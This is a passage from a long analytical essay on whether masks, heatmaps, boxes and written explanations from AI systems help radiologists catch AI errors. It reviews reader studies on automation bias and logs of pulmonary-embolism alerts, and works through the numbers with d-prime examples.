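Another drawback of help on request is the effort it takes. The mammography readers needed one click and were already looking at the right spot. Checking a sentence in a CT report means making a request, waiting for a mask and scrolling through it, and a typical report has many sentences. If people skip a one-key request on two images out of three, as Kunar's participants did, they are unlikely to make a slower one routinely without a stronger reason.

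The two situations differ mainly in timing. The mammography readers had looked at the image and found something before the software contributed anything. A radiologist who opens an AI report first has already read "left pleural effusion" before asking for help, much like the veterinary radiologists who saw the AI output with the X-ray. Asking for help at that stage may slow the radiologist down, which could be useful, but it can't replace an independent first look. A radiologist who reads the scan before opening the report, and then asks for an outline wherever the report disagrees with their reading, can test an opinion they have already formed against the outline.

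## Whether visual evidence makes readers more accurate or more trusting

The fourth premise of the oversight argument is that seeing a mask helps radiologists tell real findings from false ones. A mask could instead make them more likely to accept any finding, real or false, and a study that reports only accuracy can't separate the two effects.

In an invented example, an AI system reports 100 effusions, of which 80 are real and 20 are false. A radiologist working without masks accepts 72 of the real ones and 8 of the false ones. The radiologist correctly rejects the other 12 false ones, for an accuracy of 84%. Readers A and B, who do equally well without masks, then judge the same reports with masks.

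| | Real findings accepted (of 80) | False findings accepted (of 20) | Accuracy | d-prime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without masks | 72 | 8 | 84% | 1.5 |
| Reader A, with masks | 76 | 4 | 92% | 2.5 |
| Reader B, with masks | 76 | 11 | 85% | 1.5 |

D-prime is a standard measure of discrimination. It compares the share of real findings that a reader accepts, *H*, with the share of false ones, *F*:

d-prime = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

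z(*p*) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share *p* of the area to its left, so z(0.9) is 1.28. Without masks, the reader accepts 90% of real findings and 40% of false ones, which gives z(0.9) − z(0.4) = 1.28 + 0.25 = 1.53. With masks, reader B accepts 95% of real findings and 55% of false ones, which gives z(0.95) − z(0.55) = 1.65 − 0.13 = 1.52. So B is no better at telling real findings from false ones and has only lowered the threshold for accepting them.

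B's accuracy still rises because four in five of the reports are real, so accepting more of them adds more correct answers than errors. If half the reports were false, the same change would lower B's accuracy from 75% to 70%. Even in the original example, the share of B's accepted findings that are false rises from 10% to 13%.

The AI system reported all 100 findings in the example. A radiologist who accepted every one would show no ability to tell correct findings from false ones. But across a whole day's scans, including those the system had cleared, a radiologist who always agreed with the system would appear exactly as accurate as the system. The most useful experiments therefore report results separately for correct and incorrect advice.

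### Heatmaps beside wrong suggestions

AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* (2026) describes an experiment with an encouraging result. Filippo Pesapane's group at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan had six breast radiologists read 200 mammography examinations three times, at least a month apart. The radiologists read unaided, then with a category suggested by an AI system, and then with both the suggestion and a heatmap, a coloured overlay of the areas that most influenced the system.

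The categories resembled BI-RADS, the scale on which radiologists grade how suspicious a mammogram looks. The researchers secretly shifted the suggestion by one category in 30% of the examinations. When the radiologists saw the suggestion before deciding, they followed 65 of 180 altered suggestions (36%) without a heatmap and 32 of 180 (18%) with one. When they saw it after a first reading, they wrongly revised their answer in 34% of cases without a heatmap and 17% with one.

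Reader A would follow half as many wrong suggestions, and so would someone who had grown more sceptical of all suggestions, right or wrong. The radiologists apparently still used the suggestions, because on the unaltered examinations they were 90.1% accurate with the suggestions and heatmaps, compared with 86.2% unaided. But that comparison doesn't separate the benefit of the suggestions from any benefit of the heatmaps.

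Two features of the study's design may have made the heatmaps seem more helpful than they are. The sessions seem to have come in the same order for everyone, so the radiologists saw the heatmaps on their third look at the same mammograms. The researchers also created the AI's errors by changing the category it suggested. If they left the heatmap unchanged, it could have reflected a correct reading of the case, and the mismatch with the wrong category could have revealed the error. When a model really misclassifies a harmless spot as cancer, its heatmap will probably highlight that spot and match the wrong suggestion.

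In an earlier and larger experiment, heatmaps made no detectable difference. Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, asked 92 radiologists to grade both breasts on 15 mammograms. Eight of the 30 AI suggestions were wrong. Some participants could open only the suggestion, some could also open a heatmap, and others had a chart of the case's attributes as well. Across all groups, radiologists were right 78% of the time when the suggestion was right and 28% when it was wrong.

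The participants opened the heatmap in 83% of the cases that had one and kept it open for an average of 13% of the reading time. However, the researchers split the 92 participants into seven groups and used four of them to test attitudes to AI rather than heatmaps, so the heatmap groups could have been too small to show a modest benefit. More than half the participants read fewer than ten mammograms a week, so they were probably less able than Milan's breast specialists to judge the areas a heatmap highlighted.

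Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, also found that radiologists tended to follow the AI's suggested category when it was wrong. The 27 participants read 50 mammograms with a heatmap they could switch off, according to AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI*. When the suggestion was right, accuracy was about 80% at every level of experience. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to about 20% among the least experienced, 25% in the middle group and 45% among the most experienced, who averaged 15 years. The experiment didn't test the heatmap's effect, but having it available didn't prevent the drop.

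In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) treats simulated reading experiments as a signal of harm that needs further testing. This seems fair, because researchers have to include far more errors than a good product would make in order to have enough to analyse, and readers may respond differently to an assistant that is wrong in a quarter of cases than to a more accurate one.

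Few experiments separate a heatmap's effect from that of the AI answer it accompanies, but the review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) describes one that did. Thirty-five neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans under three conditions. Their accuracy was 82.5% with no AI, 87.7% with an AI answer, and 88.5% with the answer plus a heatmap. The answer clearly improved accuracy, but the further 0.8 points with the heatmap could easily be chance.

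### Explanations in words

An agent asked to show an effusion will probably reply with text as well as an image, so it matters how readers respond to written explanations.

AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* (2026) reports that Jiyoung Song's group at Seoul National University Hospital had ten readers assess 100 chest imaging cases with help from language models. GPT-5 got 76% of the cases right in one set-up, working from radiologists' written descriptions, while the older GPT-4o got 27% right in the other, working from the images. The researchers also scored the quality of the rationale given with each suggestion.

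Better rationales made readers less likely to reject a correct suggestion (odds ratio 0.79) and more likely to accept an incorrect one (odds ratio 1.71). If readers would otherwise have rejected 30% of correct suggestions and accepted 30% of incorrect ones, the rates would change to about 25% and 42%.

These results resemble reader B's, or are slightly worse. The odds of accepting a right suggestion rose by a factor of 1.27 (1/0.79), while the odds of accepting a wrong one rose by a factor of 1.71. If the readers had only lowered their threshold for accepting suggestions, the two factors should have been roughly equal. This comparison is rough because the estimates come from ten readers and from separate outcomes, but nothing in it suggests that a better rationale helped anyone spot an error.

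In one case, a 50-year-old woman had a mass in the front of her chest wall. The model wrongly suggested a synovial sarcoma, but its rationale scored 4 out of 5 because it described the mass well, including its position and how it took up contrast. Four of five readers accepted the suggestion. An accurate description can still support the wrong diagnosis, and so can an accurate outline, such as one of a collapsed lung that a report calls pneumonia.

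Results were more favourable to explanations in a much larger experiment. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each, for a total of 2,020 assessments. Each case had a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. The radiologists worked either without AI or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4. The ranges in the table depend on whether the explanation was correct.

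| What GPT-4 provided | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Right diagnoses followed | Wrong diagnoses followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses with brief reasons | 65% (first choice) | 2.5 points | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| A diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

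Only the 12.2-point gain is too large to attribute to chance. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps radiologists recognise and correct the model's errors. It did better than the list of five, which readers may have felt covered every possibility.

Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw a diagnosis with almost no explanation. They did better mainly because they followed right diagnoses more often and because GPT-4 was right more often when it reasoned step by step. They still did better in a statistical model that adjusted for whether GPT-4 was right. When the researchers kept only the cases that GPT-4 got right in every format or wrong in every format, the reasoning had no significant effect, although this excluded many of the cases where the reasoning could have mattered. GPT-4 got only four or five of the 20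 cases wrong in the first and third formats, so the figures for wrong diagnoses depend on very few cases.

*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) compared written explanations with heatmaps. The 85 participants were doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays, though most weren't radiologists. Each read 80 X-rays with an AI system's suggested finding: 20 with the finding alone, 20 with a heatmap added, 20 with a written explanation added and 20 with both. The system was right 70% of the time.

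Accuracy across all the X-rays was similar in the four conditions. But when the AI system was wrong, participants were 6.2 points less accurate with a written explanation than with a heatmap, and 7.3 points less accurate than with both. Written explanations made participants more likely to agree with the AI system, which they did 67.3% of the time, compared with an average of 63.8% in the other conditions.

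The same experiment also bears on the first premise, that the evidence has to look different for real and false findings. Three radiologists had rated how much of each explanation was factually correct, separately from whether the AI system's suggested finding was right. When right suggestions had good explanations and wrong suggestions had poor ones, text and heatmap together raised accuracy by 6.3 points over the suggestion alone. The poor explanations helped because they made the wrong suggestions easier to recognize. When the quality of the explanation didn't match that of the suggestion, heatmaps lowered accuracy by 4.9 points.

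Participants' own opinions were unreliable. They ranked the written explanations highest and thought the system with heatmaps was 17% less accurate than the one with text, although all four systems had the same accuracy.

Trust and reliance can also move in opposite directions. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) gave 94 radiographers and students heatmaps and yes-or-no answers from a system that was right on only 12 of 21 sets of limb X-rays. The participants said they trusted the system less by the end. Its feedback generally improved their accuracy, but not when the feedback was wrong or when students looked at X-rays that showed disease.

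### How a mask differs from a heatmap

Most experiments on visual explanations use heatmaps, and a mask is a different kind of evidence. Grad-CAM, the method behind the heatmaps in the Milan experiment and Kayser and colleagues' study, starts from grids of numbers that a neural network calculates while processing the image. It gives each grid *A*ₖ a weight *w*ₖ, based on how strongly small increases in the grid's values would raise the network's score for the finding. The heat in row *i* and column *j* is then

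heat(*i*, *j*) = max(0, Σₖ *w*ₖ *A*ₖ(*i*, *j*))

In Kayser and colleagues' network, each grid has only seven rows and seven columns. If an X-ray is 35 centimetres wide, each cell is 5 centimetres wide, several times the width of a small nodule. The smooth colours on the screen come from stretching those 49 values over the whole image.

A heatmap shows roughly where the image affected the score, while a mask marks specific voxels as abnormal. A radiologist can check the mask's edge against the anatomy, but it is much harder to say what would make a heatmap wrong. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Mammography* (2026), a review, notes that some heatmaps don't aim to locate a lesion at all and may reflect general tissue patterns or a difference between the breasts. A heatmap also normally has a hottest spot whether or not the model finds an abnormality, whereas a mask can be empty, which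 is often the most useful result for someone who doubts a finding.

These differences suggest that masks should improve readers' discrimination more than heatmaps do. Masks might also be more persuasive when wrong, because a crisp outline looks more definite than a patch of colour. Studies of boxes and overlays that mark a particular abnormality provide better evidence on both possibilities.

### Boxes around real and false nodules

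Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, had three radiologists read 180 chest X-rays with boxes and, at least two weeks later, without them. The boxes correctly marked a nodule or mass on 96 images. On 12 images with no nodule or mass, the researchers put a box around a feature often mistaken for one, such as a nipple shadow or overlapping ribs. Those 108 images closely resemble the invented example, because a box amounts to a positive finding that the reader can accept or reject. The table gives counts calculated from the published percentages.

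| | Real nodules accepted, without boxes | With boxes | Normal images called abnormal, without boxes | With false boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist 1 | 67 of 96 | 80 of 96 | 0 of 12 | 1 of 12 |
| Radiologist 2 | 79 of 96 | 95 of 96 | 5 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
| Radiologist 3 | 61 of 96 | 82 of 96 | 0 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| All three | 207 of 288 | 257 of 288 | 5 of 36 | 13 of 36 |

For the three radiologists together, the boxes raised accuracy on these images from 73% to 86%. Their ability to tell real nodules from false ones didn't improve, with d-prime going from about 1.7 to 1.6. As a group, they showed the same pattern as reader B in the example, accepting many more real nodules but also more false ones. Three readers and 12 false boxes are too few to establish a general rule, and the session with boxes always came first.

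Radiologist 2 followed the boxes, or their absence, on 95% of all images. This reader's sensitivity and specificity across the full set were 81% and 82%, very close to the 80% that the researchers had set for the boxes. Specificity had been only 63% without the boxes, so this was an improvement for patients. But because the reader followed the system so closely, they provided little oversight of it.

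The eye tracking doesn't support haste as the explanation. On the images with a correctly marked nodule, readers reached the nodule 1.3 seconds sooner with boxes, then spent 4.9 seconds longer on the whole image and looked at more of the lungs. Matsumoto and colleagues did not analyse eye movements for the false boxes. In a mammography experiment, *Automation bias in action* (2026), readers' fixations were slightly shorter when the AI system had raised a false alarm.

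In a 2022 experiment, 220 American physicians reviewed chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI system. Some saw boxes around the areas that supposedly informed the advice, and others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested disease for comparison. When the advice was right, the physicians' accuracy was 92.8% with boxes and 85.3% with comparison images. When it was wrong, their accuracy was 23.6% with boxes and 26.1% with comparison images, a difference that could be due to chance. Boxes also led physicians to accept the advice sooner, whether it was right or wrong.

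Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, tested whether a box helps radiologists reject false alarms. They analysed five radiologists' decisions on whether 90 patients needed a follow-up CT after a chest X-ray. They invented the AI results and labelled eight cancer-free X-rays "abnormal". Without AI, the radiologists recommended a CT for these eight X-rays 51.4% of the time. The false label raised this to 86.0% alone and 80.5% with a box.

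The 5.5-point difference between the two kinds of label could be due to chance or to session order, since the session with boxes always came last. But when the label was correctly "abnormal", the box made radiologists more likely to recommend a CT. Telling radiologists that the hospital would not keep the AI results, so their disagreement would not be on record, also brought the figure for false labels without a box down to 80.5%. This affected them as much as seeing what the system had marked.

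### An overlay that improved discrimination

The experiment closest to on-demand segmentation gives the fourth premise its best support. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Cerebral Aneurysms Using the HeadXNet Model* (Park, Chute and colleagues, 2019) tested a model that marked every voxel it estimated was more likely than not to be part of an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery of the brain. Eight clinicians, six of them practising radiologists, read 115 CT scans of the head's blood vessels with and without the marks, two weeks apart. Half started with the marks and half without, which keeps a fixed order from biasing the comparison.

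The marks appeared without a written verdict, as a see-through red layer in three viewing planes. The clinicians could turn the layer off to see the vessels underneath.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | d-prime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians without the overlay | 83.1% | 96.0% | 2.7 |
| Clinicians with the overlay | 89.0% | 97.5% | 3.2 |
| The model by itself | 94.9% | 66.1% | 2.1 |

The clinicians found more aneurysms and raised fewer false alarms, although the change in specificity could be due to chance. They also did better than the model alone and better than they did unaided, so deferring to the model can't explain the result.

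The model's low specificity makes this a demanding test. Its published figures imply that it marked something on 19 of the 56 scans without an aneurysm. Eight clinicians read each scan with the overlay, so 152 of these readings included a false mark. The clinicians' specificity with the overlay implies only 11 false alarms across all 56 scans, so they dismissed what the model had marked in at least 141 of the 152 readings.

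Some of the false marks were probably easy to dismiss, because a scan counted as positive if the model marked even one voxel. Park and colleagues also excluded scans with bleeding, surgical clips or motion blur, which are likely to produce more convincing mistakes. No clinician saw the model's answer without the overlay, so a sentence giving the location might have helped them as much. The overlay was also on screen from the start, whereas an on-demand mask would appear after the radiologist had read a report that said "aneurysm".

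### Following the system too little

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight, in contrast to studies that find over-reliance. In its experiment with professional radiologists, AI predictions did not improve performance on average, which the researchers attributed partly to this under-reliance. Performance did improve when radiologists had contextual information that was unavailable to the AI.

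Radiologists can underuse an AI system and still follow much of its wrong advice. Suppose a radiologist and an AI system disagree about 100 findings, the system is right about 80 of them, and the radiologist defers half the time, whether or not the system is right. The radiologist then follows 10 pieces of wrong advice and rejects 40 pieces of right advice. A researcher who studied only the system's 20 errors would report that radiologists follow half of all wrong advice, while one who studied all 100 disagreements would conclude that they underuse the system. Both would be correct, and both results come from the radiologist deferring to wrong advice as often as to right advice.

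Agarwal and colleagues also found that radiologists treat the AI prediction as if it were statistically independent of their own information. Suppose a radiologist's reading puts the odds of an effusion at 2 to 1, and a positive AI result, considered alone, has a likelihood ratio of 4. If the two were independent, the odds would become 8 to 1, a probability of 89%. But both come from the same blurred scan, so the AI result may have a likelihood ratio of only 1.5 once the radiologist has looked. The odds would then be 3 to 1, or 75%. A radiologist who also counted a mask from a related model as independent evidence would overestimate the probability even more.

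When the radiologist and the system agree, giving too little weight to the system's answer can partly offset the mistake of counting the same evidence twice. The effect of a persuasive mask is therefore hard to predict. If it made radiologists who underuse the system more willing to accept its answers, they might be right more often overall but also accept more of the errors that oversight is supposed to catch.

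### Tasks and expertise

Much of the disagreement between the experiments probably comes from differences in what readers had to judge. Once someone points to a bulge in an artery, an experienced reader can follow the vessel through the slices to see whether it is an aneurysm or a normal branch, much like following the route through Fok and Weld's maze. A suggested mammogram grade is harder to check, because highlighting an area doesn't show which of two adjacent categories it belongs in. On CT, checking for a free effusion is more like checking the aneurysm, while deciding whether a dense area is infected or collapsed is more like checking the mammogram grade.

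Readers with more expertise also seem less likely to accept wrong suggestions. In the Seoul experiment, the odds ratio for accepting them was 0.54. Without heatmaps, the least experienced radiologists in Milan followed 41.7% of the wrong suggestions that they saw first, and the most experienced followed 30.0%. The clinicians in Park and colleagues' study had a specificity of 96% unaided, so they were good at recognising normal arteries before they saw any false marks. By contrast, Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues found no difference in errors between radiologists with more and less mammography experience, though few of their participants read mammograms often.

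A mask might still help less experienced readers most, because they have more room to improve. In Milan, the heatmaps lowered the least experienced group's rate from 41.7% to 20.0%, the largest fall of any group. But each group had only two radiologists, so the larger fall could reflect those two readers' individual habits.

Experts can also rely on AI too little. Song's group warned that expertise might anchor readers to their own first answer, and the professionals in Agarwal and colleagues' study gave AI too little weight. Suppose a sceptical radiologist in the opening example uses masks and accepts 68 of the 80 real findings and 4 of the 20 false ones. Accuracy is 84% with or without masks, but d-prime rises from 1.5 to 1.9 with them. If an experiment reported only accuracy, the masks would appear to have made no difference, even though the radiologist now accepts half as many false findings.

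## Which findings clinicians check in practice, and which go unchecked

Suppose an AI system reads 1,000 scans, of which 100 show disease. It finds 88 of the 100, misses 12, and raises 22 false alarms. A radiologist who checks only the 110 positive findings and judges each one correctly will remove the 22 false alarms, but the 12 missed cases will remain uncorrected among the 890 scans on which the system found nothing.

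The fifth premise of the oversight argument is that clinicians make requests where the errors are. In this example, checking a positive finding has a one-in-five chance of exposing an error (22 of 110), while checking a negative one has a chance of about one in 74 (12 of 890). A busy radiologist who checks only positive findings therefore uses each check efficiently but leaves more than a third of the errors unchecked. Those errors may be the most harmful, because a patient with a missed clot may go home untreated, whereas a false alarm can lead to an unnecessary test or treatment.

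The radiologist may catch some of the 12 by reading the scans, without requesting any views. The premise therefore depends on whether radiologists doubt false positives more than true positives, and whether anything prompts them to look again when the system reports no finding. There appear to be no published logs of clinicians checking AI-written reports on demand, so the evidence comes from related systems that show alerts or marks.

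### Five years of alerts for lung clots

The largest set of records concerns pulmonary embolism, a clot in the arteries of the lungs. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) covers 117,063 CT scans that 389 radiologists signed between 2012 and 2024 at eight sites of an American health system. The sites introduced clot-detection software between August 2019 and July 2022, and the study includes the software's results for 53,880 scans.

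When the software detects a clot, it moves the scan up the queue and displays an orange alert. The alert previews the slice where the software found the clot, with a heat map over the suspicious area. When it detects nothing, the radiologist sees a grey indicator and no image. The radiologist can therefore view the software's evidence only for a positive result, much as with an on-demand slice view.

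The published percentages give these approximate counts.

| | Radiologist diagnosed a clot | Radiologist did not |
|---|---|---|
| Software detected a clot | 4,810 | 940 |
| Software detected none | 850 | 47,290 |

The average radiologist agreed with 84% of the software's positive results and 97% of its negative ones. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues conclude that radiologists accept negative results more readily. They may be right, but two readers who never saw each other's answers would show a similar gap, because most scans have no clot and the readers would usually agree on those. Suppose the software and a radiologist separately read 1,000 scans, 100 of them with a clot, and each detects 90% of the clots and correctly clears 98% of the other scans. If their errors are independent, the radiologist will agree with 97% of the software's negative results and 75% of its positive ones.

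Radiologists found clots on about 850 scans that the software had marked negative, so they were clearly doing some searching of their own. The 97% therefore does not prove that they stopped looking when they saw the grey indicator. But no independent panel reviewed the scans, so nobody knows how many of the 47,290 that both the radiologists and the software called negative contain a clot.

### Why radiologists rejected fewer alerts

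In the first year, radiologists rejected 30% of the software's positive results. By the second year they rejected 12%, and the rate then roughly levelled off. They disagreed with 2% to 3% of negative results throughout.

One explanation is that radiologists learned that patients with alerts usually did have clots, and adjusted. Another is that automation bias grew as they got used to the software. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues add a third possibility, that hospitals and the fear of lawsuits encouraged radiologists to agree with the software whether or not its accuracy justified it.

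The records don't show which alerts were correct, so they aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations. In a hypothetical set of 100 alerts, 80 are for real clots and 20 are false, and radiologists reject 30 in the first year and 12 in the second.

| | Real clots rejected, year 1 | Year 2 | False alarms rejected, year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | 18 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Automation bias | 12 | 12 | 18 | 0 |

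In the first row, radiologists stop dismissing real clots, while in the second they stop catching false alarms, the failure that oversight is supposed to prevent. The two cases look the same in a log that records only agreement. The software's interface also improved over the period, and several sites joined after the first year, so part of the fall may not come from changes in individual radiologists.

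Repeat scans provide a partial check. The percentages imply that 26 patients whose radiologist had rejected an alert had another scan within 30 days. The radiologist and the software both found a clot on eight of those second scans, and neither did on 17. The eight could have been clots that the first radiologist wrongly dismissed, or new ones. Another 48 patients had repeat scans after the radiologist diagnosed a clot that the software had not flagged, and in 26 of them neither found one the second time. This doesn't show that the radiologists were wrong, because clots can dissolve with treatment. Even when both had found a clot at first, both found one again on only 36% of repeat scans. Few patients had repeat scans, and those who did were probably not typical.

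Rejection rates also varied widely between radiologists. By the fifth year, the median radiologist rejected none of the positive AI results, while those at the 95th percentile rejected about half. Female radiologists rejected 12% of positive results and male radiologists 18%, and years of experience made no clear difference. Some of the variation must be chance, because many radiologists see only a few positive results a year.

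### Who looks at the evidence

The software logged whether radiologists moved the mouse over an alert to see the preview before signing the report. This on-demand check is very easy, and the average radiologist made it for 24% of alerts. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues divided 153 radiologists into four groups by how often they made this check.

| Average share of alerts hovered over | Agreement with positive results |
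|---|---|
| 8% | 81% |
| 18% | 88% |
| 26% | 91% |
| 45% | 81% |

The researchers suggest that the two groups with the lowest agreement disagreed for different reasons. Radiologists who rarely hovered may have ignored the alerts and relied on their own reading. Those who hovered most may have examined the evidence and found reasons to reject it. Those in between may have used the preview to confirm what they already thought.

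This explanation is plausible, but the table would look the same if it were wrong. The figures are averages for each radiologist, so they don't show whether anyone hovered over the alerts they later rejected. The log records every hover as one minute long, so a glance and a careful look appear the same. A radiologist who didn't hover may still have checked the clot, because radiologists had usually opened the scan before the alert arrived.

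Some of the averages are also based on little data. The 44 lowest-volume radiologists read 300 scans between them, which would include only about 32 alerts at the usual rate. The difference between the four groups is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.029), but the shape of the curve could easily change in another hospital.

The 91% agreement rate also isn't necessarily the best result. If 81% of the alerts were right, the group that hovered most might have judged every one correctly, and the group with 91% agreement would have accepted some false alarms. For the fifth premise, the useful comparison would be how often radiologists hover over wrong alerts versus right ones, which requires knowing which alerts were right.

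### When the software misses a cancer

Researchers who choose the cases know the correct answer for each one. *Automation bias in action* describes an experiment in which ten British breast-screening readers, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammography cases unaided and again six weeks later with software from Lunit. The software marked the cancer in 26 of the 40 cases with cancer and missed it in the other 14. It also put false marks on 14 of the 20 cases without cancer.

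For the 14 cancers the software missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% unaided (about ten cancers) to 39% with the software (five or six). Experienced readers could see these cancers, but in many cases they apparently missed them because the software had not marked them.

Readers also became less likely to raise a false alarm on the 14 healthy cases with false marks, where median specificity rose from 21% to 39%. The software scores each mark from 0 to 100, and a low score may reassure readers despite the mark. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a healthy case with three marks, scored 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers raised a false alarm on it without the marks, and two did so with them.

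Part of this may be less worrying, because readers called fewer cases suspicious in both groups. They may have been more reluctant to recall patients in the second session, and every reader did the sessions in the same order. But detection of missed cancers fell by 32 percentage points, while false alarms on the marked healthy cases fell by 18, so a general change in threshold probably doesn't explain all of it.

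Eye tracking showed that readers made slightly fewer fixations per second on the missed cancers with the software (0.44) than without it (0.47). Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, reports that lead researcher Adnan Taib and his colleagues interpret this as reduced search effort. A 6% drop seems too small to explain why readers missed so many more cancers. Some may have looked at the cancer and dismissed it because the software hadn't marked it.

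With on-demand checks, readers can ask the system to examine a faint spot they have noticed, but they have no reason to ask about one they missed, however good the tool is.

The software's marks also seem to determine where readers spend their time. In Taib's experiment, the median reading time was 25 seconds for cases with no marks and 34 seconds for those with four or more. Jessie Gommers and colleagues tracked the eyes of 12 radiologists reading 150 breast examinations, half of them with cancer. RSNA's *AI Spots More Lesions on Mammograms* reports that with AI support, the radiologists were more accurate and looked longer at regions that contained lesions. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* reports that they also spent less time on the rest of the breast.

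The two experiments are consistent with each other. Readers benefit when software draws their attention to the right place, but they have less attention left for a cancer somewhere else. The net effect depends on how often the software misses something that readers would have found. Taib and colleagues deliberately used a set in which it missed 35% of the cancers, so the overall harm in a clinic would probably be much smaller. But the readers had little experience reading with AI, and Paola Clauser, a radiologist at the Medical University of Vienna, warns that radiologists used to good results may overlook a change in performance after a software update.

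### How the answer key changes the result

It can be hard to tell which AI errors people accept, even when their decisions are checked against expert labels. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, scored the same decisions against two sets of expert labels and got very different results for over-reliance. The participants were 51 Hungarian high-school students with no medical training, so the experiment is evidence about how to measure over-reliance, not about how radiologists behave.

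The students looked at 50 knee X-rays for signs of osteoarthritis, once alone and once with an AI system that, by the researchers' design, was right on 35 of them. In the AI session, students gave a diagnosis, saw the system's answer with a confidence score and a heatmap, and then gave a final answer. Students agreed with a wrong AI answer in 15.6% of decisions, judged against the labels from the public collection that supplied the X-rays.

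Baltay and colleagues then had a radiologist and two trainees grade the X-rays without seeing the original labels. After discussion, the three graders placed 23 of the 50 in a doubtful grade between healthy and diseased. With the students' decisions unchanged, excluding those 23 reduced measured over-reliance from 15.6% to 11.4%, and applying the new labels to the other 27 reduced it further to 7.8%. More than half of the total reduction came from excluding images.

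The AI system made six errors on the 27 images, all of them misses, so students had no false alarms to accept. Every remaining case of over-reliance was therefore a student agreeing with the system that a diseased knee was healthy. Baltay and colleagues attribute this to the image set, and it can't show whether people catch false alarms more often than misses. The result also changes depending on whether the doubtful images are counted as healthy or diseased. The percentages in the second and third rows come from the paper's published counts.

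| Treatment of the 23 doubtful images | Over-reliance, share of decisions | Accepted misses, share of over-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 7.8% | 100% |
| Counted as healthy | 13.9% | 30% |
| Counted as diseased | 20.9% | 100% |

The new labels aren't clearly better, either. The three graders' independent ratings agreed only slightly more than chance (0.18 on a scale where 1 is perfect), and the graders tended to see more disease than the original labels did. Doubtful knees are much like the thickened linings and thin effusions that a radiologist might want to check, so a hospital trying to count the errors its radiologists accepted would face the same problem. The clot records have no independent labels, so even the direction of their errors is unknown.

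### What radiologists question

Records and test scores don't show what radiologists do when an AI result surprises them. For *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI* (2022), Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina spent more than 500 hours in 2019 observing 40 radiologists across over 1,000 cases in three departments of a large American teaching hospital. In all three, radiologists formed their own opinion before looking at the AI result, and in most cases the AI result differed from it.

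The chest radiologists used software that circled possible nodules on CT scans. When it circled something they hadn't reported, they examined it carefully by zooming in, scrolling through the neighbouring slices, changing the display window and looking at earlier scans. Lebovitz and colleagues call this "AI interrogation". One radiologist rejected one of three unexpected marks and added the other two to his findings. Another recognised two marks as normal bone jutting into the chest. The radiologists did these checks with ordinary viewing software, and on-demand slice views are meant to make them easier.

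The breast radiologists mostly gave the AI marks a quick look and dismissed them. They read over 100 patients' examinations a day and spent less than three minutes on each. One said she would "blow so many things off". After years of seeing marks on harmless scars and calcium deposits, most of them were convinced that checking wasn't worth the time.

The pediatric radiologists used software that estimated bone age from a hand X-ray and put the number straight into the report. They were enthusiastic at first, but they couldn't tell which bones the software had relied on, and they mostly ignored its results too.

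Only the chest radiologists regularly used their AI tool, although all three tools had good published accuracy and none explained its answers. Lebovitz and colleagues attribute the difference to the images. A CT scan has hundreds of slices and adjustable contrast, so a radiologist who doubts a circled nodule can gather more evidence about it. A mammogram offers less to examine, and a bone age is a single number that isn't tied to a location in the image. Radiologists seem to question an AI result when they expect looking further to settle it.

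That is encouraging for on-demand checks on CT, though the fieldwork comes from one hospital and older software. The researchers also had no long-term patient outcomes, so they can't say whether the chest radiologists were right to change their minds or whether the breast radiologists dismissed cancers.

The chest radiologists began asking questions when the AI result disagreed with their own. When the two matched, they moved quickly to the final report. They worried constantly about missing something, and one said that a result with no nodules "puts a big smile on my face". But if a radiologist and the AI system overlook the same nodule, their results also match, and nobody scrolls back through the slices.

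### Time and effort

A full CT report contains many statements, so radiologists have to choose which ones to check. Suppose a radiologist signs 40 AI-written reports in a shift, each with 20 statements, and a check takes 30 seconds. Checking all 800 statements would take 6 hours and 40 minutes, while checking two per report would take 40 minutes and cover a tenth of them.

How many errors those 80 checks include depends on how well the radiologist judges which statements to doubt. If 40 of the 800 statements are wrong and the radiologist picks at random, the checks will include about four of them. If the radiologist is five times as likely to check a wrong statement as a right one, they will include about 17. That would be a large improvement, but 23 wrong statements would still go unchecked, along with anything the reports left out. Well-written AI text may also make radiologists less doubtful,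 because better rationales made readers in the Seoul experiment more willing to accept wrong suggestions.

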